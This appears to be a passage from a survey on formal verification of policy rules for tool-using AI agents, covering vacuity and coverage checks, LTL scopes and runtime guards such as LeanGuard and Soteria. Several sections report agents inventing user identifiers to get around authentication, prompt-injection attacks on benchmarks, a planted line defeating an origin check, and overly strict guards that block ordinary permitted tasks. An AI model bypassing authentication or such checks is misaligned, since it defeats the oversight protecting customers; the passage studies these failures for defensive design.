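Suppose that 500 test runs contain no step that triggers the refund rule. Then the runs haven't tested whether the rule works. If the raw logs contain refunds, the rule probably has the wrong trigger. If they don't, then probably either the simulated customers never obtained a refund or the system doesn't log refunds. Dokhanchi and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this kind of pass "weak vacuity" and reserves "strong vacuity" for a vacuous pass on a whole model.

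Finding that a trigger is unreachable in a model is stronger evidence because it covers every run the model allows, but it is only as reliable as the model. Agentproof treats every branch of a workflow as possible, so it would count a refund as reachable even if the refund branch required "ok" from a tool that returns "OK". Conversely, if a model leaves out the refund tool, the trigger is unreachable in the model even though the real agent can still issue refunds.

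An unguarded agent that may call any tool at any step should fail the approval rule, so even an ordinary pass is suspicious. The trigger probably has the wrong name or the model is incomplete.

### Screening rules written by language models

The clearest attempt to screen generated properties for vacuity comes from hardware security. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads a chip's documentation and writes security properties. The system discards vacuous properties and has the language model translate the rest into a hardware assertion language. A commercial model checker then tries to prove each assertion.

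Ankireddy and colleagues compare their system with 11 earlier methods that use language models in hardware verification and mark all 11 as lacking a vacuity check. They write that methods without one often generate vacuous or meaningless properties.

Ankireddy and colleagues' screening rules are nine results from the literature on vacuity. Five concern how hard certain problems are to compute, so they can't help decide whether a particular property is vacuous. The most useful is Kupferman and Vardi's replacement test. Ankireddy and colleagues state it for any part of a formula, but it is reliable only if all occurrences of the part have the same polarity. Applied to both occurrences of "flagged" in G(flagged → X flagged), the test would wrongly report a vacuous pass in any model that satisfies the formula.

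The system found five bugs in a flawed chip design from a hacking competition. At least some of the generated properties therefore tested something, since a vacuous property would have passed despite the bugs. The bugs are weaker evidence about the properties that did pass. Ankireddy and colleagues chose GPT-4o as their main model because the checker could prove or refute a larger share of its properties. A vacuous property counts as proved, so that comparison is informative only if the screen had removed such properties first.

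A formula can pass a vacuity check and still be wrong, and most of the formulas that passed the automatic checks in the *NeuroNL2LTL* study were wrong. The check is also worth repeating after a language model repairs a failing rule, because the repair may weaken the rule so much that no run violates it.

A rule that Claude wrote for Agent-C shows what a check on pooled runs could add. Part of the rule joins six "read the profile first" requirements, one per tool, with "or", so that part almost never blocks a call.

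This part isn't a tautology, since an agent could violate it by using all six tools without ever reading the profile. It also passes a satisfiability check. But suppose an engineer replaces "the agent has read the profile" with false in all six places. Each requirement then forbids one tool entirely, and the whole part requires only that at least one of the six tools goes unused. Every run in an ordinary test suite is likely to satisfy that. Unless some run used all six tools, this replacement check would report that reading the profile has no effect on the result.

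## What can a set of properties leave out?

A vacuity check examines rules an engineer has already written, so it can't detect a missing rule. Suppose the shop's engineer has formalized the policy's three sentences. The customer has only one order, so the formulas can leave out order numbers.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Identify first | G(read_order → O verify_identity) |
| Approve first | G(refund → O approve) |
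| Refund once | G(refund → ¬Y O refund) |

The run ⟨verify_identity, read_order, store_credit⟩ satisfies all three rules, even though the agent compensates a customer without asking anyone. Each rule may be exactly what its author meant, but together they allow a run that the shop's owner would reject.

### Where gaps come from

A set of properties can leave out a clause of the written policy. For example, τ-bench's retail policy limits the agent to helping one customer per conversation. This clause appears among the general instructions and names no tool, so an engineer who writes properties one tool at a time could easily miss it.

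In the store-credit run, the cause is instead a second tool with the same effect as the restricted one. The word "refund" in the policy matches the name of one of the shop's tools, so the engineer has no obvious reason to look for others.

A trace may also lack a fact that the rule needs. Before a return, τ-bench's policy requires the customer to confirm the order, the items and the payment method. In Kamath and colleagues' example rule for Agent-C, a confirmation event contains only the action's name and the order number. If a customer agrees to return one lamp and the agent returns the whole order, the confirmation event is the same as if the customer had agreed to return everything. A better formula wouldn't catch this error unless the engineer first added the items and the payment method to the event.

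Finally, prohibitions never require the agent to do anything. The run ⟨verify_identity, read_order, approve⟩ satisfies all three of the shop's rules, although staff approved a refund that the customer never received.

### Coverage in model checking

The engineer can find some of these gaps by listing the tools and marking which rules could ever block a call to each one.

| Tool | Identify first | Approve first | Refund once |
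|---|---|---|---|
| verify_identity | no | no | no |
| read_order | can block | no | no |
| refund | no | can block | can block |
| store_credit | no | no | no |
| send_message | no | no | no |

Three tools in the table have no restrictions. This is harmless for verify_identity, but store_credit is missing an approval rule. The table can also hide a missing rule. Two rules restrict refunds, but neither requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, so the set accepts ⟨approve, refund⟩.

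Model checking offers a more thorough test, called a coverage check. Unlike a vacuity check, which changes a formula, a coverage check changes the model. The engineer starts with a model that satisfies every property, changes one part of it, and runs the model checker again with the same properties. If a property now fails, that part of the model is covered. If every property still holds, the part is uncovered, because the properties allow both versions.

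Hoskote, Kam and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in *Coverage Estimation for Symbolic Model Checking* (1999), and Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi developed the idea in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2001). Both papers concern hardware, where a typical change flips the value of one signal in one state of a circuit.

The shop has events instead of signals, so the natural changes are to remove, repeat or insert an event. Suppose its normal workflow has a single run, ⟨verify_identity, read_order, approve, refund, send_message⟩.

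| Change | Identify first | Approve first | Refund once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove verify_identity | fails | holds | holds | covered |
| Remove read_order | holds | holds | holds | uncovered |
| Remove approve | holds | fails | holds | covered |
| Remove refund | holds | holds | holds | uncovered |
| Repeat refund | holds | holds | fails | covered |
| Insert store_credit after read_order | holds | holds | holds | uncovered |
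| Remove send_message | holds | holds | holds | uncovered |

The shop's owner has to decide whether each uncovered change calls for a new property. An unapproved store credit is clearly wrong, and adding G(store_credit → O approve) would catch it. If customers must always hear about their refunds, G(refund → F send_message) would catch the missing message. The missing refund is harder to judge, because G(approve → F refund) would catch it but would also fail when a customer changes their mind after staff have approved the refund.

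Changing one part at a time can miss gaps that involve two parts. Removing verify_identity alone violates a rule only because the workflow still reads the order. If the engineer also removes the order read, the remaining trace ⟨approve, refund, send_message⟩ satisfies every rule even though nobody has identified the customer.

The rules catch three of the seven changes, but this 43% means little by itself because it depends on which changes are listed. Rules can also score high by being too strict. A rule that required exactly the five events of the normal run, in that order, would catch every change in the table, but it would also reject a run in which the customer only wanted to know a delivery date.

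Coverage is also limited to what the model contains. If the engineer leaves store_credit out of the model, the check never tries inserting it. The shop's refund event has no amount, so no change can turn a $40 refund into a $400 one, and the check can't show that the rules set no maximum. Coverage can't supply a requirement nobody has thought of, though it can point to behavior that no rule constrains.

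The method also needs a starting model that satisfies the rules, which an unguarded agent with no fixed workflow doesn't provide. For such an agent, the engineer could start from recorded runs that staff consider correct, change them in the same way and check the results with the runtime monitor.

### Rules about effects instead of tool names

A rule can cover equivalent tools by referring to their shared effect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in FORGE, the permit-or-deny guardrail mentioned earlier. FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a language of if–then rules originally developed for querying databases. One example policy blocks any action that sends sensitive information to an outside recipient if untrusted input influenced the action. The rule refers to an "external send" rather than to an email tool.

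The shop could use the same approach:

Deny(a) :- Compensates(a), not HasApproval(a).

This rule blocks action a if it compensates a customer and has no approval. Two more rules would state that calls to refund and store_credit each compensate a customer. In temporal logic, the equivalent is G((refund ∨ store_credit) → O approve), provided the shop intends an approval to cover both forms of payment.

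The policy now depends on a complete list of the tools that compensate customers. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. If the shop adds a gift_voucher tool and nobody adds it to the list, Compensates is false for every voucher and the rule doesn't block any of them. If the shop moves the policy to a system where the tool is called issue_credit, the engineer needs a list for that system too. A tool that runs code or sends arbitrary web requests is harder to classify, because its name doesn't show what a particular call will do.

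Other missing facts can make the same rule too strict. If an approval is missing from the log, HasApproval is false and FORGE blocks a refund that staff approved.

A default of "deny" would protect the shop from unlisted tools. In FORGE, a rule can derive "deny" or "allow" for an action, and "deny" takes priority. If the rules derive neither, the system's default applies. With a default of "deny", the agent can't use a new voucher tool until someone writes a rule that allows it. The drawback is that every harmless new tool needs a rule as well.

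An ordinary trace might show that the agent read a confidential file and later sent an email, but not whether the file influenced the email. FORGE therefore also stores a graph of which events may have influenced which others, and its rules can follow these links through any number of steps. Because the graph records only possible influence, FORGE may block an email that contains nothing from the file.

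Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the recorded facts to describe the events faithfully and the policy to match what the user intends. If the policy permits an unsafe action, the guarantee doesn't cover that action.

### The gift card in Agent-C's refund rule

A rule can cover the right tool but leave out part of the policy clause it is meant to enforce. The retail policy allows a refund to a gift card only if the card is already in the customer's account, but the condition that Kamath and colleagues print for Agent-C's return tool checks only for the text "gift_card". An invented identifier such as gift_card_0000000 would therefore pass, and so would someone else's gift card.

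The full rules or the return tool itself may still reject such a refund, but the paper's appendices give some reason for concern. They describe a database function, payment_method_works, that returns true if the customer has the payment method and it is "usable". However, the instructions for generating Agent-C's rules with a language model limit this function to two other tools, one that changes the items in a pending order and one that exchanges delivered items.

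The policy may explain this restriction. When a customer pays for a change or an exchange with a gift card, the card must hold enough money to cover any price difference, but a refund can go to an empty card. If "usable" includes having enough money, the function would wrongly reject some refunds. The return rule would then need a function that checks only ownership, but the instructions don't list one.

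The printed adversarial tasks don't resolve the question either, because none of them asks for a refund on a delivered order to a gift card outside the customer's account. The reported 0% harm therefore isn't evidence about this case, though adding one such task would test it. In two of the 17 retail tasks, the customer tries to change an order's payment method to a gift card that isn't in their account. In another two, the customer wants a refund sent to PayPal instead of the original payment method, and the printed condition rejects that refund.

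### Checking a policy clause by clause

Checking a policy clause by clause can reveal clauses that no formula enforces. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in the setup of its agent framework. A language model first drafts the formal rules from the policy and the tool descriptions. People then inspect the drafts, write any missing rules and check that every relevant clause has at least one formal rule.

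The check covers only clauses that concern an action that changes something, such as a database entry, and that a program can enforce from the record of tool calls. It might exclude a ban on reading another customer's order, because reading changes nothing, and it certainly excludes τ-bench's ban on subjective recommendations.

"At least one rule" is also a low standard, since one rule may capture only part of a clause. For example, Agent-C's printed refund condition would count as a rule for the gift-card clause even though it doesn't check who owns the card. An engineer could catch such gaps by splitting each clause into separate requirements before looking for rules. The gift-card clause would become two, that the payment method is a gift card and that the card belongs to the customer.

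One of the airline rules in He and colleagues' paper requires a refund amount to depend on data from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which stops the agent from making up a figure. But an agent that looked up a $200 fare, doubled it and refunded $400 would still satisfy the rule, because the amount depends on the lookup. Another rule would have to specify how to calculate the refund.

### Measuring coverage by blocked runs

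In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) try to measure the coverage of a set of rules from the runs it would block. Their system uses language models to turn a written policy into rules in Cedar, an authorization language from Amazon Web Services. A program checks the rules for syntax errors, contradictions and vacuous policies, and another language model judges whether the rules match the written policy.

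Mondl and colleagues tested the system on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written one with 88 rules and had hand-coded guardrails for 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules from the same policy and added others from the code of Hong and colleagues' tool server. They then replayed recorded runs and counted how many of them Cedar would have blocked.

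| Tasks | Agent's setup | Unsafe by the 23 hand-coded rules | Blocked by Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary | Typed tools | 23.0% | 57.7% |
| Ordinary | Typed tools and guardrails | 0.0% | 55.7% |
| Adversarial | Raw web requests | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| Adversarial | Typed tools | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Adversarial | Typed tools and guardrails | 0.0% | 85.7% |

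The two rows with guardrails illustrate incompleteness. No run is unsafe under the 23 rules that the guardrails enforce, yet more than half of the ordinary runs and most of the adversarial ones should have been stopped under Cedar's rules. The 0% covers only the rules that Hong and colleagues chose to code, not the other 65.

Mondl and colleagues conclude that their Cedar rules cover more of the policy and write that Cedar's rate is consistently higher, but it is lower in both rows with raw web requests. For the 300 ordinary tasks, the percentages correspond to 117 runs that broke a hand-coded rule and 91 that Cedar blocked. If both columns describe the same runs, Cedar let through at least 26 of the 117. The Cedar rules may therefore be broader than the hand-coded ones in some places and narrower in others.

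A block rate also doesn't show whether coverage is broad or the rules are too strict, because a single rule banning all changes to medical records would block every run that attempted one. With guardrails in place, Cedar came close to this, blocking 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to write to a record.

The two Cedar rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before writing. The equal counts suggest that both rules fired on the same attempts, perhaps because the recorded runs contain no restatement or confirmation steps. If so, these two rules could account for most of the blocked runs, and the rate would be weak evidence about the rest of the policy.

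Counting clauses would be more direct. The paper lists the rules that fired at least once, and 15 of them come from the policy's text and 14 from the server's code. There may be other rules that never fired on these runs. The main text doesn't include a count of how many of the 88 policy rules have a Cedar counterpart, but each Cedar rule is labeled with its source, so counting them should be easy.

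Rules about order are also hard to express in Cedar. It evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones, so enforcing "no refund without approval" would require another program to store the approval and supply it with the refund request. Mondl and colleagues list temporal rules as future work.

### What happens after a block

A guard may enforce every prohibition and still leave most tasks unfinished. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested this on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. It compared a plain tool-calling agent, one with added planning, and one whose actions also had to pass a policy check. The check intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

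Part of the explanation is that a refusal doesn't give the agent another way to finish the task. GPT-OSS-20B recovered after 21% of blocked actions in simpler tasks and almost none in complex retail tasks. Even with most bad actions blocked, the agents completed many tasks unsafely, mainly by inventing user identifiers to get around authentication.

The 94% is the highest interception rate in the study, though the abstract of the survey by Dantas and colleagues omits that qualification. Small models fail many of these tasks even without a guard, so the 5% doesn't show how much the guard reduces safe completion. Blocking doesn't always reduce it, since safe completion rose on retail tasks under Agent-C. That study used different models and rules, and Agent-C has the model try again after a refusal.

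Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the τ-bench finding as "Very Low", the lowest rating in GRADE, a system for assessing how far a body of evidence can be trusted. They note that the finding comes from one study that nobody has independently replicated. The rating means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

Soteria tries to give the agent a way to continue by checking a plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a graph of steps and conditions. A program verifies that each call meets its tool's requirements, that every path obeys the policy and that the plan can't get stuck partway. In one example, Soteria rejects a plan that cancels a reservation without checking whether the passenger has already flown. A monitor still checks each call during the run, and if it blocks one, the agent can see which steps of the plan remain.

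On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, He and colleagues report an average task success rate 1.7 times that of the best alternative, with gains of 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points depending on the model and benchmark. They also report 100% conformance to the rules that the monitor enforces, but this doesn't show whether any rules are missing. The improvement in task success is better evidence that a plan helps the agent recover.

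A plan that can't get stuck doesn't necessarily do what the customer asked. Soteria lets a plan end in a state that means the agent can't safely continue, so a plan that refused every request would never get stuck and wouldn't break any prohibition. A separate requirement has to specify when the agent may refuse. In Soteria's cancellation example, that requirement lets the reservation stay unchanged only if the policy doesn't permit the cancellation.

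## How can a rule apply to the wrong stretch, object or person?

A policy can have a formula for every clause and still fail because one formula covers the wrong part of a run. Suppose the shop bans refunds during a fraud review. The engineer has to decide when the ban starts and stops, which orders it covers, and what happens if nobody closes the review.

### Five stretches of a run

The pattern catalogue by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett has five scopes. The refund and review formulas below are adapted from *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* on the catalogue's website, Specification Patterns.

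| Scope | Where the ban on refunds applies | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The whole run | G ¬refund |
| Before | Up to the first close_review, if one comes | F close_review → (¬refund U close_review) |
| After | From the first open_review to the end | G(open_review → G ¬refund) |
| Between | From an open_review to the next close_review, if one comes | G((open_review ∧ F close_review) → (¬refund U close_review)) |
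| After-until | From an open_review to the next close_review, or to the end if none comes | G(open_review → (¬refund W close_review)) |

The catalogue's "between" and "after-until" formulas also exclude steps that open and close the scope at once. Such steps can't occur in the shop because each step there contains one event.

"No refund during a review" could describe either of these two scopes, but they give opposite verdicts on ⟨open_review, refund⟩, a run that ends with the review still open. The run passes under the between formula. Step 1 opens a review, but no close_review follows, so F close_review is false, which makes the "if" part false and the implication true. The implication is also true at step 2, because that step doesn't open a review.

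Under the after-until formula, the "if" part is true at step 1, so ¬refund W close_review must be true there too. W does not require close_review to occur, but if it never does, no later step may be a refund. Step 2 is a refund, so the run fails.

| Run | Before | After | Between | After-until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨open_review, refund⟩ | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| ⟨open_review, refund, close_review⟩ | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
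| ⟨open_review, close_review, refund⟩ | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| ⟨refund, open_review, close_review⟩ | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |

This is the intended behaviour of the catalogue's scopes. According to *Property Specification Scopes*, a rule is true of any run in which its delimiters don't occur. *Absence Property Pattern* notes that the scope is optional, so the between formula doesn't require anyone to close the review either.

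The between formula also gives its verdict too late. It is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's test, because nothing can repair ⟨open_review, refund, close_review⟩. But the violation becomes definite only at step 3, after the money has gone. A guard that blocks only definite violations would allow the refund, and the run would then break the rule when a member of staff closed the review. For a runtime guard, the engineer can write the after-until ban with past operators:

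G(refund → ¬(¬close_review S open_review))

The formulas on either side of S together mean "a review is open", so the guard can decide about a refund as soon as the agent proposes it.

The before scope can cause a similar error. The shop's rule "no refund before approval" needs the precedence pattern, ¬refund W approve. But the rule also looks like a ban with approval as its end point, which gives F approve → (¬refund U approve). This formula is true if approval never comes, so it accepts the run ⟨refund⟩.

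Tools that generate formulas from patterns can also get scopes wrong. *Incorrect LTL Property Generation for Universality and Absence Before Patterns* (fortiss, 2019) reports such a bug in a tool from fortiss, a German research institute. For "P is absent before R", the tool generated F P → (¬P U R) instead of F R → (¬P U R). The generated formula is equivalent to ¬P W R, the precedence pattern, so it wrongly rejects runs in which P happens and R never does. The tool made the same substitution for "P is true before R", generating F P → (P U R). This formula wrongly accepts a run in which P is never true even if R occurs later, and wrongly rejects a run in which P is always true and R never occurs.

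### Which order the approval covers

In G(refund → O approve), the proposition approve doesn't name an order, so the formula accepts ⟨approve(5), refund(5), refund(6)⟩, in which nobody approved the refund on order 6. Xiao and colleagues illustrate ordering with a rule that has the same gap. It forbids refunds until a policy check has happened, so a single check covers every later refund in the session.

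The first repair is to require, for every order o,

G(refund(o) → O approve(o))

This rejects the refund on order 6 but accepts ⟨approve(5), refund(5), refund(5)⟩, because O approve(5) stays true permanently. To make each refund use up its approval, the engineer can write, again for every order o,

G(refund(o) → Y(¬refund(o) S approve(o)))

The part inside Y means that someone has approved order o and no refund on o has happened since. Y evaluates this condition at the step before the refund, because otherwise the proposed refund would itself make the condition false. On ⟨approve(5), refund(5), refund(5)⟩, the refund at step 2 is allowed because step 1 is an approval. At step 3, Y evaluates the condition at step 2, which is a refund with no approval after it, so the second refund violates the rule.

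| Run | No order number | Per order, with O | Per order, with S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨approve(5), read_order(5), refund(5)⟩ | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| ⟨approve(5), refund(5), refund(6)⟩ | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| ⟨approve(5), refund(5), refund(5)⟩ | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| ⟨approve(5), refund(5), approve(5), refund(5)⟩ | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| ⟨approve(5), approve(5), refund(5), refund(5)⟩ | accepts | accepts | rejects |

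The fourth run shows that the corrected formula still allows a second refund after a second approval. If the shop wants at most one refund per order, it also needs the bounded-count rule. The fifth run shows that approvals don't accumulate. If staff had approved two partial refunds in advance, the formula would wrongly block the second one.

The after-until formula for the ban during a review must also include the order number. Without it, the trace ⟨open_review(5), open_review(6), close_review(6), refund(5)⟩ satisfies the formula, because closing the review of order 6 ends the ban for both orders.

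A quantified formula can have the wrong scope if its variable stands for the wrong thing. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through existing monitors. One of their rules requires an approval of *a* before every destructive action on *a*. But in their replay of STAC, a set of 483 attacks that each end in a harmful call, *a* is the run number. An approval of one deletion would therefore cover every other deletion in the same run. They deliberately dropped the calls' arguments for this general set of rules and kept them for a more specific set.

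A rule can also miss a violation because its quantifier ranges over the wrong set of values. In AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez extract a list of values from the trace, substitute each one into the formula and check the results separately. Suppose the shop's engineer built the list from read_order calls. In the run ⟨refund(7)⟩ the list would be empty, so the program would check no orders and the unapproved refund would pass.

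### Which customer, and whose approval

The shop's identity rule, G(read_order → O verify_identity), looks back to the start of the log. If one log contains several conversations, ⟨verify_identity(17), end_session, read_order(5)⟩ satisfies the rule even though the new customer hasn't identified themselves. The formula

G(read_order → (¬end_session S verify_identity))

rejects this run because a session ended after the identification.

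A rule can also restart its count each session when the limit should carry over. Xiao and colleagues' framework limits an agent to two transfers by comparing a session counter with 2. If the shop meant two transfers per customer, the customer could get two more by starting another conversation.

The user can change within a session too. In ⟨verify_identity(17), verify_identity(23), read_order(5)⟩, the agent identifies customer 17, then customer 23, and then opens order 5, which belongs to customer 17. The lookup rule in Kamath and colleagues' paper requires the order's owner to match some customer the agent identified earlier. Customer 17 meets this requirement, so the rule would let the agent show customer 17's order to customer 23. A separate rule enforcing τ-bench's limit of one customer per conversation would prevent this.

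Otherwise, the formula has to require that the most recent identification be the right one. For every order o and its owner c,

G(read_order(o) → (¬switch(c) S verify_identity(c)))

where switch(c) is true if the session ends or the agent identifies anyone other than c. No formula helps if a second person takes over the keyboard and the log doesn't record it.

Approvals raise the same problem. One STAC attack consists of four calls: search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. Kekatos and colleagues' keyword patterns treat confirm_for_deletion as an approval, so the sequence doesn't violate the rule. But the agent made that call itself, and nothing in the sequence shows that a person agreed to the deletion.

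In the shop, approve(o, s) could record that person s approved order o, and may_approve(s) could be true while s has the authority to do so. The rule becomes, for every order o,

G(refund(o) → O ∃s (approve(o, s) ∧ may_approve(s)))

Because may_approve(s) is inside O, the rule checks the person's authority when they approve the refund. If Ana approves a refund and then loses her authority, the agent may still pay it. If the shop wants her pending approvals to lapse, the rule must check her authority again when the agent pays the refund.

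### Time windows

An approval may also be too old. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, so the shop could write

G(refund(o) → O[≤24h] approve(o))

This requires an approval of the same order within the previous 24 hours. Limits that count steps, such as the response deadlines in Agentproof, don't track elapsed time. An agent can use ten steps in a few seconds by reading records, while a customer who takes a day to reply may add only one.

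Nested windows can reach further back than their author expects. Suppose the shop wants a review, then an approval, then a refund, and writes

G(refund → O[≤24h](approve ∧ O[≤24h] open_review))

The inner window runs back from the approval. With a review on Monday at 9:00, an approval on Tuesday at 8:00 and a refund on Wednesday at 7:00, the run satisfies the formula although the review is 46 hours old at the time of the refund. If both events must fall within 24 hours of the refund, the engineer has to add O[≤24h] open_review outside the first window.

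The logic used in proofs about a guard may not include time at all. Xiao and colleagues' elapsed-time predicate reads the framework's clock, and they state that the predicate is outside their formal model.

### One call, several steps

A single tool call can change several facts at once, and the log may record them together or as separate steps. Suppose the shop has a tool that pays a refund and closes the review in the same call. The after-until ban gives different verdicts on different records of that call:

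| How the log records the call | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One step with both facts | accepts |
| refund, then close_review | rejects |
| close_review, then refund | accepts |

The first verdict follows from the catalogue's convention that a scope includes its starting step but excludes its ending step.

The single-use approval rule also depends on how events are logged. If the log records a refund once when the agent requests it and again when the bank completes it, one payment looks like two and triggers a violation. If a staff member approves and pays in a single call, and the log records both at the same step, that also triggers a violation, because Y requires the approval to come at an earlier step.

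Xiao and colleagues count only the agent's actions as steps. They avoid the first problem by adding each tool's result to the step of the call that produced it. Kekatos and colleagues instead remove read-only calls from the stream before checking it. Their rules depend only on whether an approval happened earlier, so removing these calls does no harm, but a rule about the previous step would skip over them.

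### LeanGuard

LeanGuard, the guard that Sankar and colleagues verified in Lean, lets an engineer state several of these scopes directly. Its operators PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE correspond to Y, O and S. The engineer can give each operator a time window and can restrict it to events that share a person, a conversation or a resource.

The rule G(refund → Y approve) uses the PREVIOUS operator, Y, to require an approval immediately before every refund. It rejects ⟨approve(5), read_order(6), refund(5)⟩ because the agent read another order in between. If the engineer limits PREVIOUS to events about the same order, the guard evaluates ⟨approve(5), refund(5)⟩ and allows the refund. The engineer must still choose the scope. "At most one exchange" allows one exchange per order if the scope is the order, but if the scope is the conversation, a customer can exchange the same item again in the next conversation.

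Limiting an action to one occurrence is harder when a tool call returns no result. If the connection drops after the agent calls refund(5), the bank may or may not have paid. A guard that counts only confirmed refunds allows a retry, and the customer may receive the money twice. LeanGuard therefore records a reservation before the tool runs, which makes a single-use action unavailable from then on. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays and LeanGuard doesn't retry automatically. This prevents a double payment, but a customer whose refund never went through has to wait for someone to resolve the problem.

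LeanGuard also ties a customer's confirmation, which can be used only once, to the exact action, its arguments, the resource, the details shown to the customer and the state of the database at that time. Approval of a $40 refund would therefore not cover a $400 refund on the same order, whereas the single-use formula above would allow the larger refund.

The policies for τ²-bench contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. To prove that the guard's verdicts match the logic, Sankar and colleagues gave each rule a meaning in LeanLTL, a library for temporal logic. The proof orders the history from newest to oldest, so moving forward along the trace means going back in time. ONCE becomes "eventually", SINCE becomes "until" and PREVIOUS becomes strong next, which is false if there is no earlier event. Further theorems extend the result to the complete decision about a call, including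 the requirement to refuse the call if any evidence is missing or malformed. Lean checks the proofs once, when the engineer builds the policy.

None of this shows that a rule has the right scope, and Lean would have proved the same about G(refund → O approve). The proofs also assume that the guard sees every call and receives accurate facts from the database, and they don't cover turning a conversation into a record of consent. In the τ²-bench experiments, a separate language-model call stood in for the confirmation screen, and an audit found cases where it recorded consent wrongly, such as by omitting the customer's limit on the payment from an approval.

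Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks and on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. "Feedback" means that the guard tells the agent which rule a blocked call broke.

| Measure | Unguarded | LeanGuard, no feedback | LeanGuard, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench, runs flagged by a language-model judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
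| DTap, ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | not tested | 12.5% |
| DTap, direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap, indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | not tested | 3.8% |

The drop in completed τ²-bench tasks is statistically significant only without feedback. Many of the calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench were changes the customer hadn't confirmed (338) or involved something the customer didn't own (268).

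One of the two deliberately strict rules allows only one modification per order, which seems too wide a scope for the benchmark. If changing the address and changing the payment method both count as modifications, a customer who needs both can get only one. The rule stopped 158 calls. With feedback, completed retail tasks fell by 7.9 points, while airline and telecom tasks rose slightly. The rule may explain part of the retail loss, but the figures don't separate its effect from that of the other retail rules.

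The DTap results come mostly from a very broad restriction. The agents were allowed to read the customer's own records and public data but not to change anything, so most ordinary tasks that needed a change failed. Telecom is the fairest test because its ordinary tasks rarely need changes. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the agents still completed about 75% of ordinary tasks. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded across DTap, the guard had allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm was in the agent's written reply.

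Some of the judge's remaining flags on τ²-bench reflect missing rules. With feedback, it flagged 97 calls. Sixty concerned matters that the formal policy has a rule for, where the judge differed from the policy on consent or lacked the relevant facts. Another 34 concerned behavior that the policy has no rule for, such as transferring a customer to a human too early. The other three only read data.

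LeanGuard's developers also built a search for small changes that would make a blocked call acceptable. When run on recorded refusals, the search found a provably acceptable change for 88 of the 252 calls blocked because of their arguments. The most common change was to send a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions.

### What data adds and costs

A small automaton can monitor G(refund → O approve), but rules that refer to orders, people and times need more. A monitor for the per-order rule has to store every approved order. The single-use rule needs less memory because the monitor can delete an approval once the agent has used it. A 24-hour window lets the monitor delete expired approvals.

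Elkoussy and Perez's method of substituting every value keeps each check simple, but each quantifier multiplies the number of checks. A rule about pairs of orders would need 2,500 checks for a run with 50 orders. Xiao and colleagues keep their automata small by storing counts and remembered values outside them and reducing each comparison to true or false at the current step.

Checking rules in advance also becomes harder, because no algorithm can decide for every first-order formula whether anything satisfies it. The satisfiability and vacuity checks for plain LTL therefore don't carry over in general. An engineer can still limit the model to two or three orders, which turns the rule back into plain LTL and is enough to show that the rule lets one approval cover all of them.

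Some requirements need more than quantifiers and windows. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a limit on an error rate over a rolling period doesn't fit plain past-time LTL, which has no arithmetic. The natural choice is a logic or stream language that can add and count. A shop that wanted to cap each customer's refunds at $200 a month would need one too. One of the requirements missing from LeanGuard's telecom policy, a limit on the total data a customer may add, also involves adding up amounts.

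The larger obstacle at present is that agent logs omit the facts such rules need. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo's recorded GPT-4o runs, but also 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action there, and a list of forbidden keywords would have done equally well. In the banking tasks, where legitimate customers also move money, the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. None of the benchmarks' logs contained timestamps, so time windows couldn't be tested on the recorded attacks either.

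Three separate monitoring programs flagged exactly the same STAC attacks as breaking the rules, so a faulty monitor is unlikely to have caused the false alarms. Rules that used data in the trace, such as where a payee's details came from, separated attacks from harmless runs better. But an attacker may be able to write into that data. A single planted line defeated a simple origin check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the payee's details to the specific lookup that returned them stopped this attack without missing more attacks or flagging more harmless runs.

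## Which tests expose a faulty property?

A rule can pass the vacuity check, cover every tool that pays out money, and still give the wrong verdict on an untested run. To find such an error, an engineer needs runs whose correct verdicts are known independently of the formula. The engineer can label example traces before writing the formula, search for a trace on which two candidate formulas give different verdicts, alter the formula slightly and check whether any test fails, or generate many variants of good and bad runs.

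### Labels before formulas

Before the engineer writes anything, the shop's staff can decide which short runs they would accept. Each label in this table exposes a faulty formula, shown in the last column.

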